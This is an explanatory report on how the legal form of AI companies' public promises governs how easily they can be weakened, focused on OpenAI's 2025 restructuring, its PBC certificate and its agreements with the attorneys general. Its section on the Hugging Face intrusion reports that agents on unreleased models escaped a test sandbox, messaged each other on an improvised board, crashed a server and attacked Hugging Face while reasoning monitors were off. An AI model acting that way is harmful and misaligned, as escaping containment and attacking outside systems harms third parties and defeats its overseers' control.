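# How the legal form of an AI company's promise affects how long it lasts

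## Legal forms a company promise can take

Over about the past decade, AI companies have promised to develop the technology for humanity's benefit, test models before releasing them, hold back models that cross a danger threshold, and keep their products out of certain uses. They have made these promises in documents with very different legal forms. Some are in a certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with its state, or in bylaws, its internal rules on directors, votes and meetings. Others are in a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests and safeguards its most capable models, or in a usage policy, which covers what customers may do with its models. Companies have also made promises in terms of service, statements of principle and voluntary pledges. Voluntary pledges are announced with a government but create no legal duty by themselves.

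The type of document that contains a promise affects the promise's durability, meaning how hard it is to weaken or withdraw the text. Durability is separate from compliance, because a company can break a promise without changing its text or keep following one it has deleted.

A company might promise, "We will not release a model we judge unsafe." If the promise is in a statement of principles on the company's website, an executive can remove it in an afternoon, and outsiders can do little but complain in public. A pledge made at the White House is legally no easier to enforce, though abandoning it may be more embarrassing. The same is largely true of a safety framework, except that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish one and follow it, as Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes. If the promise is in the terms of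 service, it becomes part of a contract with every user who accepts them. A user could sue for breach but would normally have to prove a loss, and companies usually reserve the right to change their terms for the future. A usage policy mostly restricts the customer, and it commits the company only to whatever enforcement the company promises.

A promise is harder to remove if it is written into the company's governing documents. Removing it from the bylaws requires a vote, usually by the board. Removing it from a business corporation's certificate of incorporation requires votes by both the directors and the stockholders, and the company must file the change with the state. A nonprofit's board can usually amend the certificate alone, but a state attorney general can take the nonprofit to court for violating it.

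These forms differ in who can change the text, whose consent they need, what notice they owe and to whom, and who can sue over a breach and for what remedy. Whether someone can sue depends on standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. The promise's wording can matter as much as any of these. In every one of these documents, the words "we judge" let the company decide whether a model is unsafe, so even a plaintiff with undoubted standing would have to show that the company itself thought it was.

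### Certificates and bylaws

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware's corporate statute supplies most of the default rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board of a company with stock must first pass a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Finally, the company files a certificate of amendment with the state. A company can use this process to change anything it could lawfully have put in an original certificate, including its purposes.

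H2O's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a page in an open law casebook, says that a certificate is not a "forever" contract, but stresses that only the board can start an amendment. Directors and stockholders can therefore change or remove a safety promise in a certificate only by acting together, though in a young company they may be largely the same people.

A founder who wants more protection than that can use a class vote or a supermajority clause. If an amendment would adversely change the powers or special rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must approve it separately. Deleting a bare sentence about unsafe models would not trigger a class vote, because the sentence is not a right that belongs to any class of stock. The power to elect directors is such a right when it is given to a special class. Anthropic gave that power to its Class T shares, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds,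 as Anthropic's outside counsel Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. As for supermajority clauses, the Delaware Code provides that if a certificate requires a larger vote than the statute does, only that larger vote can repeal the requirement. If a clause requires an 80% vote to alter the safety promise, a bare majority therefore cannot delete the clause first and then the promise.

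Delaware's default voting rules make a nonprofit's purpose easier to change than a company's, though people tend to assume the opposite. Delaware nonprofits are nonstock corporations, and a majority of the governing body can amend the certificate with no further vote, unless the certificate also requires the approval of members.

Bylaws are even easier to change. The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter lets stockholders, or a nonprofit's members, change them, and the certificate may give the board that power as well. Most certificates do, according to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 109*. Stockholders or members still keep their own power, and bylaws may not contradict the certificate. Members of a nonprofit can sometimes defend their position in court. In one case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, a board had amended the governing documents in 2019 and 2020 so that general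 members kept little beyond the right to elect directors. A member sued, and the board replied that the directors, as "special members", could still vote on the bylaws. The court let the claim proceed. If a nonprofit's only members are its directors, there is no member outside the board who could bring such a claim.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's for-profit arm. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. This duty is light, because any informed and disinterested decision fulfils it unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A board that released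 a risky model after reading the test results and weighing the commercial case would very probably fulfil this duty.

Few people could challenge the directors' decision anyway. Directors owe members of the public no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue over the balance. At the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives for OpenAI, 2% is about $14.6 billion. For a listed company, the threshold falls to $2 million worth of shares if that is less, so going public would allow many more stockholders to sue, though under the same lenient standard. Damages are also unlikely, so a stockholder would mostly be asking for a court order. Companies can shield directors from damages, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under that rule, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance has committed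 neither, unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

The reporting duties of a public benefit corporation (PBC) provide little information to outsiders. The company must give its stockholders a statement on its progress toward its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the statement unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

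These are all defaults, and a company can write stricter terms. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring, writing as Not For Private Gain, objected that PBC directors would have no primary duty to advance the charitable mission unless the certificate modified their obligations. That is a fair reading of the statute, so a reader learns far more from a particular PBC's certificate than from its status as a PBC.

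PBC status has also become easier to give up. Until July 2020, a PBC needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding stock to do so, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The firm puts the threshold in the original 2013 statute at 90% of each class. To attract more companies, lawmakers made it easier to become a PBC in 2020, and the same amendments abolished the special vote for leaving. An ordinary majority is now enough unless the company's certificate requires more.

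### Charities and the attorney general

A charity has no owners to police it, so states give that job to a public official. In California, the attorney general is primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that they comply with their articles of incorporation, under section 12598 of the Government Code. The attorney general can also recover the costs of a successful enforcement action from the defendants. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

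A nonprofit's certificate is easier to amend than a business corporation's, but an official has the standing and staff to enforce it. That official may choose not to act. In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join a suit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The office wrote that Musk had not shown how joining would benefit the public. An outsider who believes that a charity has abandoned its purpose will usually have to persuade such an office first, and has no general right to make it sue.

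### Public statements, contracts and deception

A company that publishes a promise to the public has rarely made a contract. At common law a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange, and a person who only reads a web page has provided neither of the last two. Courts are also reluctant to enforce terms too vague to apply. The main exception is promissory estoppel, which may allow a court to enforce a promise without a bargain if the company should have expected somebody to rely on it, that person did so to their detriment, and it would be unjust not to enforce it. A donor, or an employee who turned down another job, might be able to argue this, but a member of the public who is only worried about an unsafe model would struggle to.

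In the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements and gives only a "typical" condition for stepping aside, a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. It does not specify who would estimate that chance. It also has no amendment rule, so nothing in it prevents OpenAI from rewriting it.

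The OpenAI Charter is easy to confuse with OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, because lawyers commonly call such a certificate a "charter". The nonprofit filed its certificate in Delaware in December 2015, more than two years before the Charter was published. Clark (2018) told Congress in April 2018 that the recently published Charter "governs" how OpenAI approaches its mission, but it has never had the legal force that the word suggests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI uses "charter" in both senses. One paragraph refers to the company publishing the "OpenAI Charter", and another restricts changes to the "PBC Delaware charter", which is a certificate of incorporation. OpenAI (2026) has since described its work as guided by five "core principles", which are set out in another separate document.

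A promise that is not a contract can still be unlawful if it deceives. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A company would face a serious legal risk if it advertised the sentence about unsafe models while releasing a model that its own staff had judged unsafe. It would not face that risk if it meant the sentence when it wrote it and later withdrew it openly, because the claim was true while it stood and customers could see the withdrawal.

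A company that quietly changes a promise may be breaking consumer protection law. In February 2024, the FTC's *Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive* (2024) warned companies against loosening their data practices, for instance to train AI on customers' data, and telling customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). The FTC had brought a similar case some twenty years earlier, when it charged Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, with changing its privacy policy to share consumer data without telling customers or getting their consent. The reasoning applies only partly to safety promises, because Gateway's customers had already handed over their data under the old policy, whereas someone who reads a safety pledge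 has usually handed over nothing. Private citizens also cannot sue under the federal statute, though some state consumer laws allow them to.

### How openly a company revises its text

Outsiders can only object to changes they know about, so how a company revises a promise matters as well as what it removes. The least open way is to change the web page without telling anyone. In early 2025 Anthropic removed from its website several commitments it had made with the Biden administration in 2023, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later said the company still intended to honour them, as People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). If Clark was right, the commitments still stood after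 their text was removed, so the text and the commitments need separate records.

A revision counts as quiet if the company doesn't announce it, or if it announces an "updated" policy without saying what it removed. In the second case, readers have to compare the old and new versions to find what was removed.

A company can be more open by publishing the changes themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It gave the new version a dated address, and its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, included a part headed "New and retired sections". A full marked-up text is better than a list like this, because the company chooses what goes on the list.

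The strictest arrangement requires the company to tell an outsider before it acts. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General requires its nonprofit to give 21 days' written notice before consenting to any change in the public benefit corporation's mission. The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete one does not count as filed. Three weeks is enough time for an attorney general to prepare a lawsuit, though the memorandum contains no express veto over a change of mission. It ends only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Anthropic's certificate also entitles the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust to advance notice of certain key board actions, Morley and colleagues write, although the company chose the first trustees itself.

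A company can announce a policy change without letting users refuse it. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) examines policy changes by YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok in the last five months of 2025. It classifies them by the timing and channel of disclosure and by whether users could refuse. The platforms often gave advance notice of significant changes, but in the sample, only LinkedIn offered an opt-out. LinkedIn had also begun using data for AI training in the United States without announcing it even in the policy document. The sample is small and includes no AI laboratory, but the same three measures apply equally well to changes in a safety framework.

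### How changes come to light

An amendment to a certificate of incorporation takes effect only when the company files it with the state, so there is an official record of each change. Delaware keeps no such record of bylaws, though a charity may have to disclose them elsewhere. OpenAI (2017) included its certificate and bylaws in a charity registration in California, where the California Attorney General's *Regulations Adopted Pursuant to the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers* open such records to public inspection.

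Evidence of what a company's web page used to say comes from saved copies. General web archives such as the Wayback Machine save pages at irregular intervals. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, which should date any edit since then to within hours, but not earlier edits. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the companies' published safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

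The Midas Project, the watchdog group that spotted Anthropic's deletion, runs a tracker called Watchtower that records both edits and breaches. The group campaigns on these issues and reads company conduct critically, but readers can check its findings against the published texts. One finding concerns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. According to Gallagher, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred deployment of any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI had not changed the framework's text, so a tool that only compares versions of a document would have found nothing.

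Companies sometimes change a policy without recording the change in any document. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and recorded which questions the models refused. Shifts in these refusals revealed changes in company policy, including some that nobody had announced. This method can detect changes to rules about what a model will discuss, but it would not reveal that a company had quietly raised the level of danger at which it withholds a model, because that decision leaves no trace in any single answer.

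## OpenAI's nonprofit purpose and the 2025 restructuring

Since 2015 OpenAI has promised that its technology will benefit the public rather than a small group of owners. The promise has appeared in its certificate of incorporation, the OpenAI Charter, agreements with investors and nine annual tax filings. Since October 2025 it has also appeared in the certificate of a public benefit corporation (PBC) and in a signed agreement with California. OpenAI has reworded or replaced most of these texts. Some changes required a formal vote and a public filing, while others required only different wording on a form, and press coverage has not always distinguished between them.

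### The certificate and the bylaws

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation from December 2015, reproduced in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), states that the nonprofit's purpose is to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence." It also states that the technology "will benefit the public", that OpenAI will "seek to open source" it "when applicable", and that the corporation does not exist for anyone's private gain. The certificate does not mention safety or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI later defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

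Another article dedicates the corporation's property "irrevocably" to these purposes, but the purposes themselves can be amended by the ordinary Delaware process. OpenAI used that process in April 2020, and its purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), in which law professors, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees opposed the company's later restructuring. The amendment may not have freed everything OpenAI already held from the earlier purposes. The letter quotes a rule of charity law that a charity must use contributions for the purposes for which it received them, and OpenAI received at least some of its $130.5 million in donations before the change.

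The January 2016 bylaws allowed only the nonprofit's members to amend them and made the directors its only members. The certificate, however, stated that OpenAI had no members. The conflict made little practical difference, because the same few people held the votes under either document. The bylaws allowed one to seven directors. When OpenAI registered in California in 2017, it listed three (Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Christopher Clark), so two votes would have been enough to rewrite the bylaws.

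### The Charter and the capped-profit company

OpenAI's 2018 Charter states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in somebody else's interest, and a web page cannot create one. OpenAI's directors owed such a duty because they ran a charity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, quotes the leading companies' promises to humanity side by side. Although the OpenAI and Anthropic quotations sound alike, they differ greatly in legal force, because OpenAI's comes from the Charter and Anthropic's from a certificate of incorporation.

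Under its Charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI. The stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promises to step aside for a safety-conscious rival, fits this view of the mission.

In 2019 OpenAI gave the Charter some of the legal force it had lacked. It had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power it needed, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the subsidiary's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the cost of their own stake. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covers a company in the same group, opens with a similar warning that the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles takes precedence over any duty to make a profit, and that the company "may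 never make a profit". Nonprofit-law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) concluded that OpenAI had designed the structure to put its charitable purposes first, but that the structure still needed a board willing to oversee it.

These agreements also capped each investor's profits at a fixed multiple of the original stake, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, gives the multiple as 100. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore have received at most $1 billion. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped these profits and that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The commitments prevented investors from demanding more than the cap, but they gave the public no contractual right to keep it. The investors also stood to gain if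 OpenAI agreed to drop it.

### Mission wording in the tax filings

American charities describe their mission each year on their tax return, Form 990. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption, so the wording has some legal weight. But a charity can change the description each year without amending its certificate of incorporation.

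Willison compared the mission descriptions in OpenAI's filings from 2016 to 2024. In 2018 OpenAI dropped a passage about building AI "as part of a larger community" and openly sharing its plans. In 2021 it changed its stated aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely", so that the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its filing for 2024, OpenAI cut the description to one sentence, in which the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

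Only OpenAI's filings for 2022 and 2023 contained "safely", although all the earlier ones referred to "safe" AI technology. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly reported that every filing before the word's removal had contained it. The filings contain six versions of the mission, so it changed five times rather than six. The phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had described OpenAI in every filing up to 2023, disappeared at the same time as "safely".

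None of this altered OpenAI's legal purpose. The one-sentence version on the tax form closely follows wording that had been in the certificate since April 2020. In October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice still described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, argues that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when the mission does not mention it. Gioino quotes OpenAI as responding that the words changed "to serve the same goal". OpenAI's directors also had a safety obligation outside the mission statement, which weakens Ebrahim's argument. By the time OpenAI released that filing in November 2025, the PBC's certificate contained an explicit rule about safety decisions.

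### The board's powers in November 2023

The hardest test of the bylaws came in November 2023. Under the 2016 version, the board could remove any officer "with or without cause", subject to the officer's employment contract, and the members could remove any director. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article written just after the crisis, the board could still add or remove directors by majority vote and would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The board's six directors were the co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and the independents Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

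The board dismissed Altman as chief executive, alleging without details that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman chaired the board but did not know about the meeting. The other directors soon removed him from the board, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, pushed to rehire both men, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming company Twitch. Employees protested, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI then reconfigured its board, and Altman later rejoined it (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

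The directors could dismiss Altman as chief executive without amending anything, and no court reversed their decision, but they could not stop the staff from leaving. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* takes the episode as proof that the enterprise had begun to function as a for-profit company. That may be right, but the board also weakened its own position by never telling employees what Altman had supposedly concealed, which left them little reason to accept the decision. The board might have lost even if it had explained itself, and a single episode cannot show whether its lack of control over the staff or its silence mattered more.

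### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 outcome

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional company without profit caps. In December OpenAI announced a plan for a new public benefit corporation to run the business. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares and hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

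OpenAI mainly argued that it needed capital and talent to pursue its mission, and that its competitors could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that a petition against the plan rested on "serious misconceptions". Obsolete reports that OpenAI also said in the letter that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the nonprofit's control.

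Not For Private Gain replied that no sale price could make up for losing control. It compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The disagreement is about whether a better-funded OpenAI serves OpenAI's purpose. It does if humanity is better off with OpenAI leading the field than with a rival leading it. The critics argued that the strongest reason to believe this was a charity's control of OpenAI, which the plan would have ended. The plan would also have put the business largely beyond the reach of the attorneys general, whose authority covers charities.

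On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI kept its plan to abolish the profit caps. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Obsolete counters that the caps matter only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, so investors would have little reason to fight them unless they thought that possible.

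OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that this reward gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed where caution might serve the public better. The nonprofit also lost its reserved right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. The group nevertheless called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

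The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but under the PBC's certificate, so can holders of two-thirds of the shares, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the October 2025 holdings, and assuming one vote per share, the other stockholders would have needed about nine-tenths of their combined shares to remove a director without the Foundation.

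The restructuring also changed the rule the board used to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023. Dismissal now takes two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) attributes this finding to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk. The PBC had eight non-employee directors in September 2026, so dismissal required six votes. The Foundation's board could avoid this requirement by replacing PBC directors, which OpenAI says it can do at any time, but almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board.

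### What OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta described the result as concessions his office had secured through extensive negotiations. OpenAI and the Attorney General signed a memorandum setting out the concessions.

Under the most important term, the PBC's certificate must require its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than PBC directors' usual duty to balance interests, which still applies to everything else, including lobbying and pricing.

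The memorandum puts the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, in charge of overseeing safety. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair must not sit on the PBC's board but may observe all of that board's meetings. The nonprofit and the PBC also had to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. The attorney general receives that contract, but OpenAI has published neither it nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore do not know which decisions count as safety decisions.

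As long as the nonprofit holds the Class N shares, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the article of its certificate containing the mission, sell the company, or create new shares that can vote on directors. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice of a change of mission, a change of control, or a cut in the rights of the Class N shares.

Delaware's conditions are nearly the same as California's, including the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases and the 21 days' notice. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), only California required OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and to give notice before moving them. The larger difference is in legal form, because OpenAI signed an agreement with California, while Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection in return for OpenAI's commitments. If OpenAI broke a commitment, California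 could sue on the agreement, and Delaware could still rely on its authority over the nonprofit.

### Deleting the mission-only rule

Suppose that OpenAI's leaders decided that the mission-only rule was costing the company too much and wanted to remove it. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement places the rule in Article III of the PBC's certificate, so the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The PBC's board passes a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable.
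2. The nonprofit's board notifies the attorneys general and waits at least 21 days, if the deletion counts as a change of mission.
3. The nonprofit's board approves the amendment in writing.
4. Holders of a majority of the PBC's voting stock approve it. At the October 2025 holdings, the Foundation and Microsoft together had about 53%.
5. The PBC files a certificate of amendment in Delaware, and the rule is gone.

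No public official has to approve any of these steps. During the 21 days, the attorney general can demand more information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. If the attorney general does nothing, the nonprofit can consent on the twenty-second day. To stop the amendment, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge.

California would have good arguments that OpenAI agreed to the rule in a contract it cannot end alone, and that the nonprofit's directors would breach their duty to the mission by consenting. OpenAI might answer that the memorandum only records that the certificate "contains" such a provision, without committing OpenAI to keep it. A court might well reject that reading because it would leave the state with so little, but the drafting allows it.

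It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have to give notice before deleting the mission-only rule, which governs how directors weigh the mission. The 21-day clause covers a change to the "mission as set out in" the certificate, and an amendment could delete the rule without changing the mission itself. A separate clause requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but it sets no number of days. Naming the mission-only rule in the 21-day clause would have removed the doubt.

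The nonprofit could also give up its control of the PBC and its approval rights, which last only as long as it holds the Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the decision to relinquish those shares, "if ever", belongs to the nonprofit's board. The memorandum does not forbid surrendering them, but doing so would almost certainly count as a change of control, so the 21 days' notice would apply, and the directors would still have to show that the surrender served the mission. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing, so the question may soon become practical. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

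### The first year under the new structure

The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before a final review, and that nobody had resisted. This testimony is the best evidence that the arrangement works in practice, but it comes from the committee's own chair, and the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

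The nonprofit and PBC boards remain almost identical. OpenAI says it wanted the same people on both "to avoid fragmented governance". A director who approves a decision for the PBC will therefore often be asked to check it for the nonprofit. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. They run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards. This may remind them that they have separate duties to each organization, but it cannot remove any conflict of interest.

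In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He can observe the PBC's board but cannot vote on it. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The appointment came about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for having a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Two of the eleven directors now meet that description, which the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, calls the "bare minimum".

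Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who do not sit on the PBC's board. California instead requires that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the directors already in office should have left the PBC's board. In describing its structure, OpenAI said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which supports that reading. The critics accept that the appointment met the requirement, and California does not seem to have objected.

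### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious safety failure of the year began in May 2026, when agents running on unreleased models in OpenAI's own testing found a way out of the sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. Agents working on separate tasks also began to exchange messages on an improvised board. Not For Private Gain, drawing on reports from OpenAI and outside investigators, describes several missed chances to stop them. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

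Around 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over a weekend. They ran code on its production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

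Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain rates the PBC as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. This evidence supports the rating less than it seems to, because the rule limits what directors may consider and does not set a standard of care. If directors never heard of a problem, they did not put profit ahead of the mission when deciding how to handle it. Proving a breach would require meeting minutes or testimony about why directors made a particular decision, and neither is public.

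California has since sued over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses both the Foundation and the PBC of misleading and endangering the public by testing models they knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight. The state filed in San Francisco Superior Court, which the memorandum names for disputes, but the caption cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, which apply whether or not a business has signed an agreement. Under these laws, the state can argue about what OpenAI did and told the public without having to show what its directors were thinking.

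### The critics' assessment and the annual report

In the same September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against 20 commitments. It rated the company compliant on five, presumed compliant on eight and potentially noncompliant on three. Of the other four, one was partly met, one was uncertain and two were not yet due. The five rated compliant mostly concern things an outsider can check, such as the location of the headquarters, the ownership of the Class N shares and the wording of the mission. The group presumed compliance on most of the eight because it had found no sign of a breach. It found no amendments to the PBC's certificate since the restructuring.

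The lower ratings mostly concern how the nonprofit does its job. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the PBC, and the nonprofit had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's full role, but his description still fits poorly with its power to halt releases. The assessment also criticizes how OpenAI has handled its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

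The group campaigned against the restructuring, and it based some of its ratings more on suspicion than on proof. It also credits OpenAI where the evidence is good, as with Kolter's testimony. OpenAI does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, although Christiano's appointment addressed one of the complaints within days.

Some of the missing facts should come from the PBC, which must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published its first report when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026. The report was due around the end of October, and it is not clear whether it has been published since.

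### The Charter and the 2026 principles

OpenAI has left the Charter in place and published a newer statement alongside it. The copy on its website in June 2026 still contained the stop-and-assist clause, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. One reason for the Charter to stay is that the memorandum requires the PBC to publish it. A lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions", but it is weaker protection than that suggests. The clause is not in the PBC's certificate, and the Charter is not on the list of documents that the PBC needs the nonprofit's approval to amend. The memorandum also doesn't require 21 days' notice of a change to the Charter. It refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address, without attaching the text or giving a date, so OpenAI could argue that publishing a revised Charter at the same address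 would satisfy the memorandum.

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a list of five principles for its work. *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) called it a new mission statement and found it less concerned with AGI than the Charter was. The mission itself did not change, since it is in the certificates, which nobody had amended. The new document leaves out any promise to step aside for a rival, as Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out. One of the five principles, adaptability, reserves OpenAI's right to change course, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*. In the new document, OpenAI also promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change, which it never promised in the Charter.

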